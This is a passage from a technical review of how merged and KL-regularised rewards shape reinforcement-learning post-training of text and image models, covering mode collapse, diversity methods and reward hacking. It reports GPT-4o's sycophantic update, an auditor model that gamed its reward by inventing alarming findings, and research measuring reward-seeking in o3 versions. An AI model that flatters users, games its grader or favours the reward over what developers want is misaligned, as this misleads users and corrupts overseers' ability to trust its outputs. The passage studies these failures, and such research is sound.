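If two responses start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring response ends up about 7 times as likely as the other with β = 0.05, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.01. With β = 0.001, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as a common setting, it ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely. If the two rewards are exactly equal, the responses keep their starting odds at any β.

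The penalty permits this because narrowing the range of outputs lowers the reward only slightly. Li and colleagues calculate that when a policy drops one of two equally common kinds of answer, its divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.69. At β = 0.01, the penalty then subtracts 0.007 from the reward. Keeping only the best thousandth of the starting policy's responses subtracts 0.069.

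*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the loss of variety in a policy's outputs. The proof correctly shows that every response that starts with some probability keeps some, but a response with odds of 10⁴³ to 1 against it will never appear in practice.

A strong penalty can also hold back a better answer that starts out rare. In a toy example, GX-Chen and colleagues gave one answer a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1, but made the first about 6.7 times as likely at the start. By the formula, the two answers end up equally likely at β = 0.25 / log 6.7, or about 0.13. As predicted, the final policy gave the worse answer more often at β = 0.15 and the better one more often at β = 0.10.

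### Why merged scores leave fewer ties

Suppose a prompt has ten equally good answers that start out equally likely. A pass-or-fail check gives them all a 1, so they stay equally likely. A merged score might instead give them 0.90, 0.91 and so on up to 0.99, for reasons unrelated to quality. The table shows how the best policy would divide its probability among the ten.

| Reward | Top-scoring answer | Top three together |
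|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, any β | 10% | 30% |
| Merged score, β = 0.05 | 21% | 52% |
| Merged score, β = 0.01 | 63% | 95% |
| Merged score, β = 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Exact ties become rarer as developers add criteria. If two good answers each have an independent 50% chance of meeting each minor yes-or-no criterion, they tie 50% of the time on a single criterion and about 18% of the time on the total of ten equally weighted criteria. If the ten criteria have weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, the answers tie only 0.1% of the time. With finely graded criteria, they almost never tie.

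However, averaging also makes the gaps between scores smaller. If one graded score has an irrelevant error with a standard deviation of 0.1, two equally good answers typically differ by about 0.14. At β = 0.01, a gap that size makes one answer over a million times as likely as the other. Averaging twenty such scores with independent errors cuts the typical gap to about 0.03 and the odds to about 24 to 1. A merged score can therefore preserve more variety than a single graded score, though still less than a pass-or-fail check.

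GRPO can cancel this benefit. It normally applies the KL penalty separately from the normalised reward, so dividing the rewards by a standard deviation of 0.05 has the same effect as making β twenty times smaller. The division therefore magnifies the oversensitivity that Viswanathan and colleagues found in reward models.

### Collapse in a task with two right answers

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number, in the right format, earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They tried several values of β and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the policy ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the model already favoured before this training.

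The formula alone doesn't predict such a complete collapse, because tied answers should keep their starting odds. The path that training takes may explain the rest. For example, a very simple policy with one adjustable score per answer might write "1" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and something invalid otherwise. If valid answers earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8. An average gradient step raises each valid answer's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and that average, which is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "1" and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for "2". The odds therefore shift further toward the more common answer until the invalid answers disappear. The KL penalty should eventually restore the starting odds, but only weakly if its multiplier is small.

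Models also lose variety on reasoning tasks. According to *The Choice of Divergence*, training against a verifier often raises accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. It proposes replacing the usual KL penalty with other measures of divergence.

One candidate is the forward KL divergence, measured on the starting policy's responses, which charges heavily for abandoning text that the starting model often writes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then

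π(y) = βπ₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. For the two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, this gives odds of about 20 to 1 at β = 0.01, compared with 22,000 to 1 under the usual penalty. That is much milder, but the lower-scoring response still becomes rare, and tied answers still keep their starting odds. More variety isn't always useful either. In a maths experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results with the usual penalty, probably because the forward version kept the policy more random than the task required.

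### Rewards that pay for variety

GX-Chen and colleagues also propose changing the reward so that the best policy is varied. Their method, MARA, chooses a threshold above which a response counts as good. It leaves lower rewards alone and gives every good response y the reward

R(z) + β log(π₀(z)/π₀(y))

where z is the good response that the starting model was most likely to write. A good answer that starts 15 times rarer than z gets an extra 0.027 at β = 0.01. Putting this reward into the formula for π* cancels the starting probabilities, so all the good responses end up equally likely.

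In the number task, many runs with MARA learned to produce 1 and 2 almost equally often. The results were less clear for Qwen3-1.7B trained to answer creative questions. The table gives the score from a reward model not used in training, the average number of functionally distinct answers, and a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning.

| Training | Separate reward model | Distinct answers | Difference in meaning |
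|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

GRPO hardly changed the number of distinct answers, so there was little collapse to fix by that measure. Each count has a standard error of about 0.25, so even MARA's best result is only a modest improvement. GRPO did make the answers more similar in meaning, and MARA didn't reverse this. In two drug-discovery tasks, MARA found more high-scoring molecules on average, but broader measures of chemical variety barely changed.

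If developers set the threshold on a weighted sum, a medical reply that omits vital advice can still count as good. Length is also a concern because every extra token makes a text less probable under the starting model, which increases its bonus. A hundred extra tokens, each with a 50% probability under the starting model, would add 0.69 to the bonus at β = 0.01.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, which boosts rare outcomes. The policy then settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards, so two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 have odds of 10 to 9. This works well if bad answers earn nothing. But if one good answer earns 1.0 and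 nine poor ones earn partial credit of 0.5 each, the policy gives the good answer only 18% of the time.

Other methods reward variety across a group of responses. *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, by Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, extends GRPO with a reward based on how often each valid answer appears in the group, which encourages the policy to use all valid answers equally. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to write a different kind of good response in each of several numbered modes. Users can also choose a standard mode that gives one confident answer.

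These methods still need a sound measure of quality. The reward model in *Forty Shades of Blue* favoured long answers even to questions that called for short ones, and the length penalty didn't fully correct this. A model could therefore learn to give varied answers that are all padded. Simply adding a diversity score to a weighted sum also rewards varied wrong answers, so the score needs a gate like the one for brevity.

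### When the reward changes during training

The formula assumes that the reward stays the same, but a model that grades itself changes its own reward as it learns. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, score its own answers from 0 to 9 and used that score as the reward in GRPO. The 2,400 prompts were mostly about the model itself and moral dilemmas. Zhong ran the training 60 times, with two ways of asking for the score. All the runs used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, yet they all ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answers as worthy of full marks.

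Within a run, the answers to different questions were largely consistent, so a model can lose variety even when the reward doesn't favour any particular outcome in advance. Zhong calls this a toy project. Many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, which makes their claims about feelings hard to interpret.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

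OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.10 lower than a frank one, and users' ratings score it 0.15 higher. If both replies start out equally likely and β = 0.01, the best policy under the primary signal alone is about 22,000 times as likely to give the frank reply as the flattering one. If the reward becomes the average of the two signals, the flattering reply scores 0.025 higher and is about 12 times as likely as the frank one, even though the primary signal still penalises flattery.

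OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let some users try updates early, and to block releases over behavioural problems even when other measures looked good. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised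 changes to training methods.

This is good evidence that adding a plausible criterion can spoil a reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment, and the company did not report training a version without the new signal.

### The spread of the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a second, much smaller habit: its models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include the two words in a check of its verbal habits.

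The cause became clearer after an even larger increase with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare training outputs containing the creature words with outputs from the same tasks without them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

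One mention of a goblin does no harm to an answer, so this resembles the case of ten equally good answers with slightly different scores. But mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion whether or not the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, even though the reward applied only when it did. The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, so it would predict an increase only with the Nerdy prompt. The same network writes all the responses, so a habit learned on one kind of prompt can carry over to others. OpenAI also found many of the creature words in examples that it later used for ordinary fine-tuning, which may have spread the habit further.

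OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then and still had the habit. OpenAI therefore instructed it in Codex not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, as PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reported.

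### Habits that pay across many tasks

Training also selects a model's overall approach to a task. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation on its own, either by how concerning its findings were or with a yes-or-no reward. In both versions, the auditor gamed the reward by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

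A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to game. Training also had to include models with nothing hidden, because the auditor otherwise raised too many false alarms. When these models made up half of each training batch, the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. Its audit quality score was 72.7, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model.

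A more general strategy, which researchers call reward-seeking, would be to work out what the grader rewards and produce it, whatever the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often chose what the grader rewarded.

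The effect may depend on the model or on how developers train it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning against verifiers. The result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't contradict the original result, because it comes from a training course project and Olmo 3's training differs from o3's in many ways.

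Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. With the same computing power, it predicts, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose training has 1,000 updates, divided equally among several kinds of task, and each update on a task multiplies the odds of a trick specific to that task by e^0.05. A general strategy starts with odds 1,000 times lower than each trick's and gains only a factor of e^0.01 per update, but it gains from all 1,000 updates. Its odds therefore grow about 22,000-fold, to 22 times each trick's starting odds. With 10 kinds of task, each trick gets 100 updates and its odds grow 148-fold, so it still leads the general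 strategy. With 20 kinds, each trick gets 50 updates and its odds grow only 12-fold, so the general strategy overtakes it.

An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, even a very rare tendency to seek reward can dominate if training is varied enough. But many useful skills also work across tasks. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example, which is general without being reward-seeking. Varied training should favour these skills too, so the theory doesn't imply that developers should make training narrower.

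The theory suggests that mixing many graders into one reward makes tricks that fool only one of them earn less, while habits that raise every grader's score keep their full advantage. Under rubrics, writing long, padded answers is one such habit. Rubric Dropout could also leave these habits with their advantage, because it mainly discourages template answers tied to a few criteria.

However, the prediction is about the variety of training environments, not the number of criteria in one reward. A rubric with twenty criteria for one kind of medical question may still give the policy a narrow task to learn. The experiments with o3 and Olmo 3 compared versions from different points in training, so they don't show whether combining more criteria makes a model more likely to side with its grader. To find out, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same prompts for the same length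 of time, changing only the number of criteria in the reward.

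## Image and video models trained on several rewards

Developers also often merge several scores when they use reinforcement learning to train models that generate images from text prompts. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), for example, describes an image model trained with one reward for visual quality and another for matching the prompt. Images are a useful comparison with text because anyone can see a missing background or a duplicated arm.

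### How the training works

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, often over 40 or 50 steps, until a picture remains. Reinforcement learning treats each step as an action. The policy takes the noisy picture, the step number and the prompt as input, and produces a slightly cleaner picture. Only the finished picture gets a reward. GRPO then applies each picture's advantage to every step that produced it, just as it applies a text's advantage to every token.

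A flow model also turns noise into a picture in steps, but the starting noise fixes the whole path, which leaves nothing to explore. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) solves this by adding fresh noise at each step. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), this raised accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects, from 63% to 95%. *DanceGRPO* (2025) also applies GRPO to video models, but the detailed evidence on combining rewards comes from still pictures.

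These are the most common rewards:

| Reward | What it scores |
|---|---|
| CLIP | How closely the picture matches the prompt |
| Aesthetic Score | How attractive the picture is |
| HPSv2.1, PickScore | How likely people are to prefer the picture |
| GenEval | 1 if the objects, counts, colours and positions are all right, otherwise 0 |
| Text recognition | The share of the required letters that a program can read in the picture |

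### What each reward produces alone

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates images as sequences of tokens, on different rewards. Training on the human-preference score HPS produced over-saturated colours and made the model worse at placing the right objects. Training on an object detector produced simple scenes centred on the objects, with less variety and realism, and lowered preference and aesthetic scores.

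*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports similar patterns in diffusion models. Preference rewards led to recurring styles, colours and visual templates. GenEval led to missing or simplified backgrounds, sometimes very early in training. GenEval gives a picture of two cats a score of 1 whether the background is a furnished room or a blank wall, and its detector probably makes fewer mistakes with the blank wall.

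In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) used text recognition as the reward and got shop signs with the right words but noisy pictures and blurry backgrounds. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues put high-contrast image artifacts in the same category as excessive length in text. Both are surface features that raise the score and are easier to produce than real quality.

### Three rewards instead of one

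Liang and colleagues wanted a more precise signal than one advantage for the whole path. As in PPO, they trained a second network, the critic, which in their case predicts the final reward from the partly cleaned picture. Before normalisation, the advantage at each step is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that step. If the critic predicts 0.3 at step 10 and 0.8 at step 20, and the final reward is 1, the advantages are 0.7 and 0.2.

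The critic has a separate output for each reward, so it can learn their different scales. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) scored 0.50 on GenEval with separate outputs, compared with 0.42 with a single shared output. Its CLIP and HPSv2.1 scores were also higher with separate outputs.

The researchers trained SD1.5 and the newer SD3.5-M for 300 iterations on one reward at a time, and then on CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval together with equal weights.

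| Model and method | GenEval, trained alone | GenEval, three rewards | HPSv2.1, trained alone | HPSv2.1, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, GRPO | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| SD1.5, critic | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| SD3.5-M, GRPO | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| SD3.5-M, critic | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Each score was lower when training combined three rewards than when it targeted that score alone, but the pictures looked better. When Liang and colleagues added HPS to GenEval, the policy still produced the right objects and again placed them in fuller scenes. They report that combining rewards delayed the gaming and made it milder. The shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so they recommend stopping training early.

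They also found that a KL penalty only slowed the gaming. Runs with and without the penalty looked equally bad once they had reached similar rewards. They don't report the same comparison for combined rewards, so the milder gaming there may only reflect slower training. Using three rewards slows progress on each one, so after 300 iterations the policy has had less chance to exploit any of them. The evidence for milder gaming consists of example pictures, with no human ratings.

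The paper's method of combining the rewards may matter too. Its appendix describes a data set in which each prompt has its own reward type. If training scores a picture only on that reward, a high HPS score can't make up for a poor GenEval score. The rewards then interact only because one network generates all the pictures, much as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread from one personality to the others.

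### Comparing models at the same score

Comparing models on other measures is fairer when all of them have been trained to the same score. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained SD1.5 with seven methods until each reached an Aesthetic Score of about 6.0, then compared the results on 12 other measures.

The paper's own method, SGPO, changes the reward as the picture forms. In the early steps, it rewards moving away from the starting noise. In the middle steps, the reward is the Aesthetic Score plus a bonus for large changes that bring the picture closer to the prompt. In the late steps, it penalizes departures from the picture the untrained model would have made. The table compares SGPO with two earlier methods, DDPO and TDPO. The last column shows how much the pictures differ from one another.

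| Model | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | CLIP | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.243 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.239 | 0.601 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.232 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.244 | 0.653 |

Methods that reached nearly the same Aesthetic Score differed widely in their side effects. SGPO came first or second on all 12 measures, while the next best method did so on five. Its other scores held up well until the Aesthetic Score reached about 7, then began to fall. In a user study with PickScore as the reward, people also preferred SGPO's pictures to those from two untrained models and two models trained with other methods.

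The match is inexact because TDPO's gain in Aesthetic Score was about 23% larger than SGPO's. SGPO's training also uses CLIP to decide which changes earn the bonus, so CLIP is not an independent test of SGPO. The experiment compares training methods rather than single and combined rewards, but the same design would show whether combining rewards reduces gaming or just slows training.

### Improving on every reward at once

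Average scores can hide a policy that improves some pictures and spoils others. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, therefore count how many individual pictures improve on every reward. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on all K rewards and higher on at least one. For N prompts, with Rᵢ for the trained model's scores and Bᵢ for the untrained model's, they define

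joint domination rate = (1/N) × the number of prompts where Rᵢ dominates Bᵢ

joint collapse rate = (1/N) × the number of prompts where Bᵢ dominates Rᵢ

They used four rewards. CLIP and ICT score the match with the prompt, and HPS and HP predict human preference. Their training method works as follows:

1. Before training, the model makes 50 pictures for each prompt. The pictures that no other picture dominates form that prompt's Pareto front.
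2. Training moves the scores of new pictures towards this front. Optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, decides which point on the front each picture should approach.
3. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o inspects sample pictures for known defects. If it finds one, the system drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the model. It dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600.
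4. Once training is stable, the remaining rewards, ICT and HP, set new targets from the best pictures made during training.

Unlike GRPO, this method passes the reward models' gradients directly into the image model. The ordinary loss that Ba and colleagues criticise is C minus the weighted sum of rewards, where C is one maximum score used for every prompt. They argue that using the same C for every prompt causes gaming, but a constant doesn't affect the gradient. A more plausible advantage of their method is that its targets are scores that real pictures have reached, so training pushes scores up less once new pictures match them.

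The weights in the table are in the order ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS.

| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS alone | 20.77% | 8.03% | 3.06% |
| HP alone | 36.15% | 13.73% | 4.11% |
| Weighted sum, 1:1:1:1 | 26.59% | 12.68% | 3.19% |
| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 28.31% | 13.42% | 2.57% |
| Pareto method | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

The equal-weight sum raised the average of all four scores, but only 12.68% of pictures improved on all four. A low joint rate doesn't prove gaming, though. On the individual rewards, 51%, 52%, 47% and 83% of pictures improved. If those improvements were independent, about 10% of pictures would improve on all four, slightly fewer than observed.

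The largest reported gain, almost 12 points over training on HP alone in the first column, should be treated with caution. Ba and colleagues report that training on HP alone improved 52.45% of pictures on ICT and 90.26% on HP, so at least 42.7% must have improved on both, unless the win rates include many ties. The table gives 36.15%. If the correct figure is at least 42.7%, the gain is at most 5.3 points. The first column also counts only the two rewards that the Pareto method used in its final stage.

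Human judges also favoured the Pareto method. Ten annotators compared its pictures with those of other models, using prompts drawn from a set of 300. They preferred it to the untrained model 76.3% of the time, to training on HP alone 61.3% of the time, and to the 2:3:2:3 sum 79.6% of the time. Against the Pareto method, the four-reward sum did no better than the untrained model, and HP alone, the best single reward, did better than both. All the reported percentages equal a whole number of wins out of 93, so each may rest on only 93 comparisons, fewer than the 300 prompts suggest.

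One explanation is that the sum included weak rewards. On human preference data, CLIP picked the preferred picture only 60.3% of the time and HPS 72.9%, while ICT and HP reached about 88%. This comparison may be biased toward ICT and HP, because both models and one of the two data sets come from an earlier paper by the same group.

### A cleaner test of combining two rewards

Hong and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of combining rewards, because they trained the same model on HPS, on the object detector, and on both. GPT-4o then graded the pictures on a separate benchmark. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro:

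| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| Object detector | 0.4445 | 0.5170 | 0.5435 |
| Both | 0.4780 | 0.5697 | 0.6755 |
| Both, plus artifact score | 0.4775 | 0.6470 | 0.5880 |

Each reward alone lowered realism, but combining the two raised all three grades above the untrained model's. On this benchmark, combining rewards helped more than the researchers suggest when they conclude that it only partly reduces gaming. They base that conclusion on other scores during training and on the pictures, which still had unnatural colours, distorted objects and duplicated limbs.

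The last row adds a score designed for those defects. A vision-language model checks each picture for unrealistic artifacts, using instructions that the researchers refined automatically on about 200 example pictures. Adding this score raised realism in every setting they tried, at both model sizes, but usually lowered GPT-4o's ratings of the pictures' attractiveness slightly. GPT-4o's grades stand in for human judgment, and the researchers report no human comparison of the trained models.

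### Whether the rewards make different mistakes

Averaging cancels only the errors that scorers don't share, and several popular image rewards, including HPSv2, PickScore and the Aesthetic Score, are built on CLIP. Their training data differ more than their designs do. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes PickScore's data as about 500,000 comparisons from a public website, and ImageReward's as about 137,000 expert rankings of pictures from another source. ImageReward is also built on a different base model, BLIP, and the newer HPSv3 on a much larger vision-language model. Even HPSv3 agrees with human choices on only 72.8% to 85.4% of pairs, depending on the test set, according to *HPSv3* (2025).

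Reward models trained on different data can still miss the same flaws. Hong and colleagues tested the reward models on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one intact picture and one with visible defects. Counting ties as half right, HPS was correct 53% of the time, close to chance. ImageReward did best of the existing models, at 68%. The Aesthetic Score was correct only 42% of the time, so adding it to a combined reward could make defects more common.

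The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, so when its score is added to HPS, only HPS affects which picture scores higher in those pairs. The two rewards make different mistakes about colour and composition, which may be why combining them helped, but neither provides much information about distorted objects.

*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) used reward models to choose training examples for two models that fill in missing parts of pictures. Training on an ensemble's choices ranked first or second in 11 of 12 evaluations by public reward models for one model and 7 of 12 for the other, and in three of four evaluations by GPT-4. But for one of the two models, public reward models rated training on HPSv2's choices more favourably than GPT-4 did. The researchers suspect that HPSv2 shares biases with many of the other reward models, which would limit the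 benefit of an ensemble.

He and colleagues use disagreement between rewards as a warning instead of adding the scores. Their method, GARDO, trains on one reward and calculates

U = share of the batch that the picture beats on the training reward − average share it beats on two other rewards

If a picture scores higher than 95% of the batch on text recognition but only 20% on the Aesthetic Score and 30% on ImageReward, U is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the pictures with the highest U, and He and colleagues found that penalising about 10% of pictures was enough to prevent gaming. However, defects that all three rewards miss would not raise U.

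### Loss of variety in pictures

Image models also suffer mode collapse, as TDPO's drop in variety shows. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) says most work on training image models has focused on efficiency and overlooked this problem.

Rewarding the policy for keeping its choices random is a common safeguard for text models, but it works poorly here. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) found that Flow-GRPO's pictures became less varied even though the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, stayed constant. The amount of noise added at each step is fixed in advance, and training changes only where the noise is centred. Different starting points can therefore lead to nearly the same picture without any step becoming less random.

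In a toy problem with several equally good clusters of outputs, He and colleagues found that a weak KL penalty led to mode collapse and a strong one kept the reward from rising. GARDO therefore increases the advantage of pictures that are both good and unlike the others in their group. It never turns a negative advantage positive, so bad pictures get no bonus for being unusual. This resembles the gated diversity rewards for text.

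### What carries over from text

Image and video models have several of the same problems. Most image rewards are finely graded, so GRPO can turn a meaningless difference between two good pictures into a large advantage. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) credits the work on Pref-GRPO with identifying this as a cause of gaming in image models. Pref-GRPO compares pictures in pairs instead, which He and colleagues say requires much more computing power.

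With pictures too, a high preference score can offset a missing object in a weighted sum. GenEval's pass-or-fail result could serve as a gate, so that a picture earns credit for beauty only when its objects are right. The comparisons by Liang, Hong and Ba and their colleagues don't include such a gate, so its value is still unknown.

The main practical difference is that people can often see the damage. Checking a long medical answer for false claims takes an expert, but anyone can spot striped textures or an empty background in seconds. Models can also help. GPT-4o agreed with human experts about whether gaming had occurred for 90.5% of 200 pictures. Loss of variety is harder to notice because each picture may look fine, and the repetition appears only when someone looks at many together.

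Because the damage is visible, early stopping is a natural safeguard, but developers have to notice the damage in time. A falling average score can help them decide when to inspect the images, though it doesn't identify which reward caused the problem. For one prompt where experts saw gaming from step 200, Ba and colleagues report that the average CLIP score fell from 0.288 at step 100 to 0.159 at step 500, while the ICT and HP scores rose. They still argue that simple statistics can't replace visual inspection, because they found no clear warning in the average rewards.
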